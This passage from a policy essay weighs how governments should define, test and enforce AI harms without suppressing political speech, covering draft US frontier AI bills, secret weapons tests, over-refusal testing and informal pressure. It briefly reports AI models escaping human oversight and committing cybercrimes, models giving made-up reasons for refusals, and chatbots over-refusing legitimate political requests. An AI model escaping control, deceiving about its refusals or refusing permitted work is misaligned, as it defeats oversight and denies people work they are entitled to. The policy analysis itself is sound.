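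A Chinese official could argue that protecting the state protects people, because the collapse of public order in the last century killed millions. This argument deserves a serious answer, since people do die when states collapse. But it justifies a rule against imminent violence much better than a rule against strikes or rude cartoons, unless one also believes that ordinary criticism leads to collapse. Somebody who believes that will think the causal test is reckless. Evidence such as how countries with free criticism have fared could change their mind, but the item on the national image discourages a Chinese chatbot from discussing it.

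## Who should write, run and review government harm tests

Even good criteria fail if the body that applies them gains from silencing critics. A minister can accept that every safety rule needs a victim and still claim that each embarrassing story has one. The six criteria leave many questions to judgement, such as how likely violence is and whether a milder measure would work, and an official whose career depends on the answers is a poor judge of them.

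### Four tasks and one ministry

Checking a model against a list of harms involves four tasks: writing the list, running the tests, deciding what happens to a model that fails, and hearing the developer's appeal.

Suppose one digital ministry does all four, and a dam bursts after the ministry's own sensors gave a warning that nobody read. Chatbots start telling people about the warning. The ministry's list has long, and reasonably, included false information during emergencies, so the ministry can suppress the story without inventing a rule. Its testers add 30 questions about the dam to their test question bank and mark any mention of the warning as false because the ministry's inquiry hasn't confirmed it. A popular chatbot fails, and the ministry suspends it until the developer retrains it. The developer appeals, but other officials in the same ministry decide the appeal.

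Taking any task away from the ministry would help, but a country that can separate only one should probably start with the power to impose consequences, because falsehood laws have gone wrong mostly where an official could act before a court had ruled. If the ministry had needed a judge's approval to suspend the chatbot, it would have had to show that the warning never happened, which it couldn't do. If parliament had written the list instead, the entry on emergencies would probably still be there. An outside tester might have waited for evidence about the warning before grading the answers. An independent appeal might have reached the right answer too, but perhaps a year later, long after the developer had retrained the model.

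Separation can also leave a regulator too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a draft American framework that would require the federal testing centre to evaluate advanced models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would bind only as far as the centre had the staff to keep up. The deadline protects speech because an official can't punish a developer by delaying the evaluation. But it could also allow a dangerous model to be released before the centre had time to finish testing it.

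### What each safeguard would cost

Separating capability tests from content rules is probably the most useful safeguard, because it stops officials from using one as leverage over the other. An agency that tests for malware and also polices misinformation can hint that it will judge a developer's malware results more leniently if the developer's chatbot criticizes the president less. Two separate agencies would find that trade harder to make. Separation does require duplicate staff in a field where few people can do the work. A few harms also fall between the two agencies, such as a cloned voice announcing a false polling date. Those probably belong with the content agency, since it should have the weaker powers. The UK institute's promise to leave free speech alone is a version of this separation, but ministers made that promise and can withdraw it, whereas a statute would be harder to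 change.

Publishing the categories and a sample of the questions carries little risk when the topic is political, because reading a question about a strike can't injure anyone. In the dam story, outsiders would then have noticed 30 new questions about one dam. One objection is that developers will train their models on whatever the tester publishes, so the scores will soon mean little. A tester could avoid this by publishing each year's questions only after replacing them.

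A required test for over-refusal of political criticism would counter the incentive to refuse too much. The tester would send a model matched requests for flyers, poems and petitions about many governments, always including the tester's own, and publish how often the model refused each. The Oversight Board sent 14,000 requests to 10 models, so the expense is hardly an obstacle. A more serious objection is that a state that penalises a company for declining to write flyers is telling it what to write, and the state would also be choosing the flyers. Publishing the results without a pass mark avoids most of this problem, and a university could choose the requests. Developers should not write the requests, since China's must-answer questions show how easily a company can pass a test it wrote itself.

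Courts are slow, and judges often defer to governments on national security. For content rules, the delay usually does little damage, so the government should have to win in court before it restricts anything. France's 48-hour election hearings show that judges can be quick when the law requires it. If a model helps people make a virus, however, the government should be able to act first and justify its action to a judge within days.

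An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again. Without one, a restriction adopted during a riot can last until somebody is willing to risk lifting it. However, renewing restrictions takes work, and renewals can become routine. A dangerous model is also still dangerous after 90 days. Expiry dates may therefore be more useful for categories of content than for weapons. For example, a legislature could let each content category lapse after three years unless it votes to renew that category.

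Publishing enforcement figures is the easiest step, and Singapore shows that a government can do it without much trouble by announcing every direction issued under its falsehood law. A register for AI should also count informal requests, releases that officials delayed, and changes that developers made afterwards. Officials will object, correctly, that this discourages frank conversation with companies. Discussions of an unfixed security flaw should stay private for a while, but it is much harder to justify privacy for discussions of a model's opinion of a minister.

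### Checking tests that have to stay secret

Weapons tests are the main exception to the rule that tests should be published. A poisoner could learn from published questions about nerve agents which steps experts consider hardest, and could use published results to choose a model that answers them well. A developer could also train its model to decline only the published questions. But if the questions are classified, officials could add some about protest organisers without outsiders knowing.

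Outside reviewers with security clearance could check secret tests for political questions without having to judge the science. They would draw questions at random, ask whether each one concerns a weapon, an attack or a loss of control, and publish the number that don't. If 40 of 2,000 secret questions were political, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The reviewers should also see any results that officials used against a company, as well as the grading rules, because a neutral question can be graded by political criteria.

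Governments already give some outsiders this kind of access. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation sees secret material and publishes reports. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a similar role in counterterrorism, but its members are a weak check on the President if he can dismiss them. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members, which left the board without a quorum.

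In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to tighten their control of frontier AI on security grounds regardless of what critics write, and worries that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht would divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. Reviewers with security clearances would be a modest example of this. In the United States, they would need new legal rights to see the classified hacking assessments, because the director of the National Security Agency controls access to them.

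### What would justify stopping a model in the United States

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI (the most capable models). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the House referred the bill to committee in July. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is precise about what counts as a catastrophic risk. The model must be likely enough to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

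- help with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Applied to some possible outputs, the definition gives these results:

| What the model does | Could it count as a catastrophic risk? |
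|---|---|
| Gives a novice new, practical help with a nerve agent | Yes, if the attack could hurt more than 50 people |
| Attacks a power grid without supervision | Yes, if the damage could be large enough |
| Repeats weapons information that anyone can find in a library | No, the bill excludes it |
| Writes a protest flyer against the President | No |
| Clones an official's voice to give a false polling date | No, because people lose votes, not lives or property |
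| Spreads a rumour that takes $2 billion off a company's share price | No, because the bill doesn't count lost share value as damage |
| Runs fake accounts that urge a mob to kill, and 60 people die | Doubtful, because the bill lists murder but not incitement |

Political content is therefore not among the harms, and a Secretary of Commerce would have to interpret the text very loosely to include it. The exclusion for available information is also well drafted because it doesn't cover information available only from other AI models, so one developer's carelessness doesn't excuse the others.

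The Secretary could stop a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This limit is weaker than the word "imminent" suggests, because a model can pose a present risk of an attack that is years away. Under *Brandenburg*, the lawless action itself has to be imminent. The bill's looser wording may be right for a bioweapon, because waiting until an attack is close could mean waiting too long. It would be a serious mistake in a law that covered speech, so the wording is worth reconsidering if anyone proposes adding disinformation to the list.

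According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days and then a final one that expires after 90. The Secretary can renew the final order only on a fresh finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Congress receives every order. The bill includes most of the safeguards that the falsehood laws lacked. But the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days, a long time in an industry that replaces its models every few months. Hardly any company will risk defying a provisional order, because doing so for its full term could cost $450 million, at up to $10 million a day. Since developers will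 almost always comply while they wait, how soon they get a hearing matters more than their right to one.

The July bill separates the four tasks only partly. An Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license private organisations to assess the largest developers. The Secretary would impose the orders, and the courts would hear appeals. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, so both writing the requirements and imposing the orders stay under the Secretary's control. The licensing rules repeatedly require the private assessors to be independent of the AI industry, but do not require them to be independent of the government. An assessor that cleared a model the White House disliked would depend on a political appointee for its licence. Expert panels would advise on issuing and revoking licences, which might help if their members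 were hard to replace.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls the bill unusually promising. Using several competing outside assessors helps protect speech because they are harder to pressure than one agency. But each developer chooses and retains its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to please developers. According to Transformer, Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials have less to enforce, whether for political reasons or against a reckless developer.

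The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would go further. Schiff's statement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Transformer reports that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An official could then stop a model by doing nothing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an official has to issue a written order that a judge can read. Treating silence as approval after a deadline would solve that problem for speech, but would bring back the risk of releasing a model that nobody had finished testing. Automatic review by a judge after the deadline might be a fair compromise.

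The SAFE AI Act, which three House members presented in November, is still a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. Evaluators with access to the training instructions could find out whether a refusal came from a government request, which outsiders almost never can. But they would also give the government a private way to make such requests, so a log of the evaluators' requests seems essential. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Of the draft's powers, this is probably the safest for speech, because a court decides each case and normally requires an injury. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities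 grow. Such a limit doesn't obviously help any political side, though an exemption from it could be a valuable favour.

Both bills need a definition at least as narrow as the FRONTIER Act's. "Dangerous" or "unsafe" would be too broad, since officials have used both words to describe jokes.

### Pressure without an order

A narrow definition of harm limits what officials can order more than what they can hint. Suppose a delayed release costs a developer $10 million a day, and an official remarks that the review might go more smoothly if the model were fairer to the president. The developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the official means it and could hold up the release for 45 days. Its expected loss is $4.5 million, and softening the model's answers might cost a tenth of that. So the developer gives in, even though it thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, and there is no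 order for a court to review.

The US Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court ruled that people who blamed officials for the removal of their social media posts had no standing to sue, because they hadn't shown a close enough link between the officials and the removals. A chatbot user would find that link even harder to prove, since she may not know that an earlier version of the model would have answered her.

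The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made this argument about AI most pointedly. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. Megan Iorio, whose organisation wants stronger rules for tech companies, shares the worry. She told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that officials' wish to control which viewpoints people see is probably the largest First Amendment danger in AI.

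People on the other side think some models could kill thousands. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. The coalition argues that companies have not been fully transparent about them, and that voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow. If a model can help a novice start an epidemic, a fine afterwards comes too late. Somebody has to be able to stop the release, and a developer that has spent billions on the model is badly placed to do it.

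The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that penalties must not depend on "political whims", and ARI also wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a model. Londoño objects that limits are missing, and such a procedure could supply them. The two sides differ mainly over whether a new power would replace the government's informal powers or be added to them.

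The export controls on Anthropic's models are the best evidence so far. The government stopped those models without a law designed for the purpose. LawAI, which studies AI law, objects that the government used ad hoc and possibly unlawful powers and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this soon, but takes no side on whether the decision about Fable was wise. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) similarly suggests that the current approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the one that approves medicines. Such an agency would at least have to follow published rules.

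Without a statutory power, officials will often improvise one, which is worse for speech. The July FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That is one of its best provisions, but an official could avoid it by giving another reason, such as foreign policy. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any such bill would protect speech better if it also barred officials from using export controls, contracts or merger reviews to influence a model's lawful political answers, though a company would still have to be willing to sue.

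### If companies write the list instead

Another answer is to keep governments out of defining harm altogether. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that private companies have the right to build their own viewpoints into their models, and that users who dislike the result can leave. Models differed widely in the Oversight Board's tests, which supports the claim that users can leave, since they can often find a model that will help.

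But leaving the definitions to companies transfers control of speech to them. A handful of executives then decide what millions of people can write with these tools, and many of those people never chose a model. The Oversight Board explains that one model may power a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service and an independent writing app, and that the businesses building on it may struggle to override the developer's restrictions. A pupil whose school bought the writing app can't switch to another one. Companies also listen to governments, so an official's request can end up in a company's usage policy.

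It still seems better to let companies set their own rules than to leave this to a ministry, because a state rule would apply to every model at once. Users need companies to be honest about where the rules come from, and most of the Oversight Board's advice is about this. The Board asks companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training until after release. It also asks them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. When a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure causes a refusal or shapes an answer, it says the company should tell the user which it was and name the country and the restriction.

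The Board has some experience of this working. In 2024, on its recommendation, Meta began telling users when it had removed their post because of a government request. The Board also notes that social networks sometimes hide a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A chatbot could likewise refuse a request only in the country whose law forbids it, so a protester in Brisbane would get her flyer about the King of Thailand even if a user in Bangkok did not.

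Accurate notices will be harder to give for chatbot refusals than for removed posts, however. When a platform removes a post, somebody decided to remove it, and there is usually a record. A refusal that a model learned in training may have several causes, and the developer may not know them. The notice would be even less reliable if the model wrote it, because models generate made-up reasons for their refusals. Companies could give accurate notices now for filters that enforce a particular law. For trained refusals, they would first have to check the training data and tuning, as the Board also recommends.

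Some governments forbid disclosure, and a company has little reason to report informal pressure from the agency that will review its next model. A law could partly address this by requiring officials to log every request they make about a model's answers. An auditor could then compare the officials' log with the company's and ask about any request that appears in only one.
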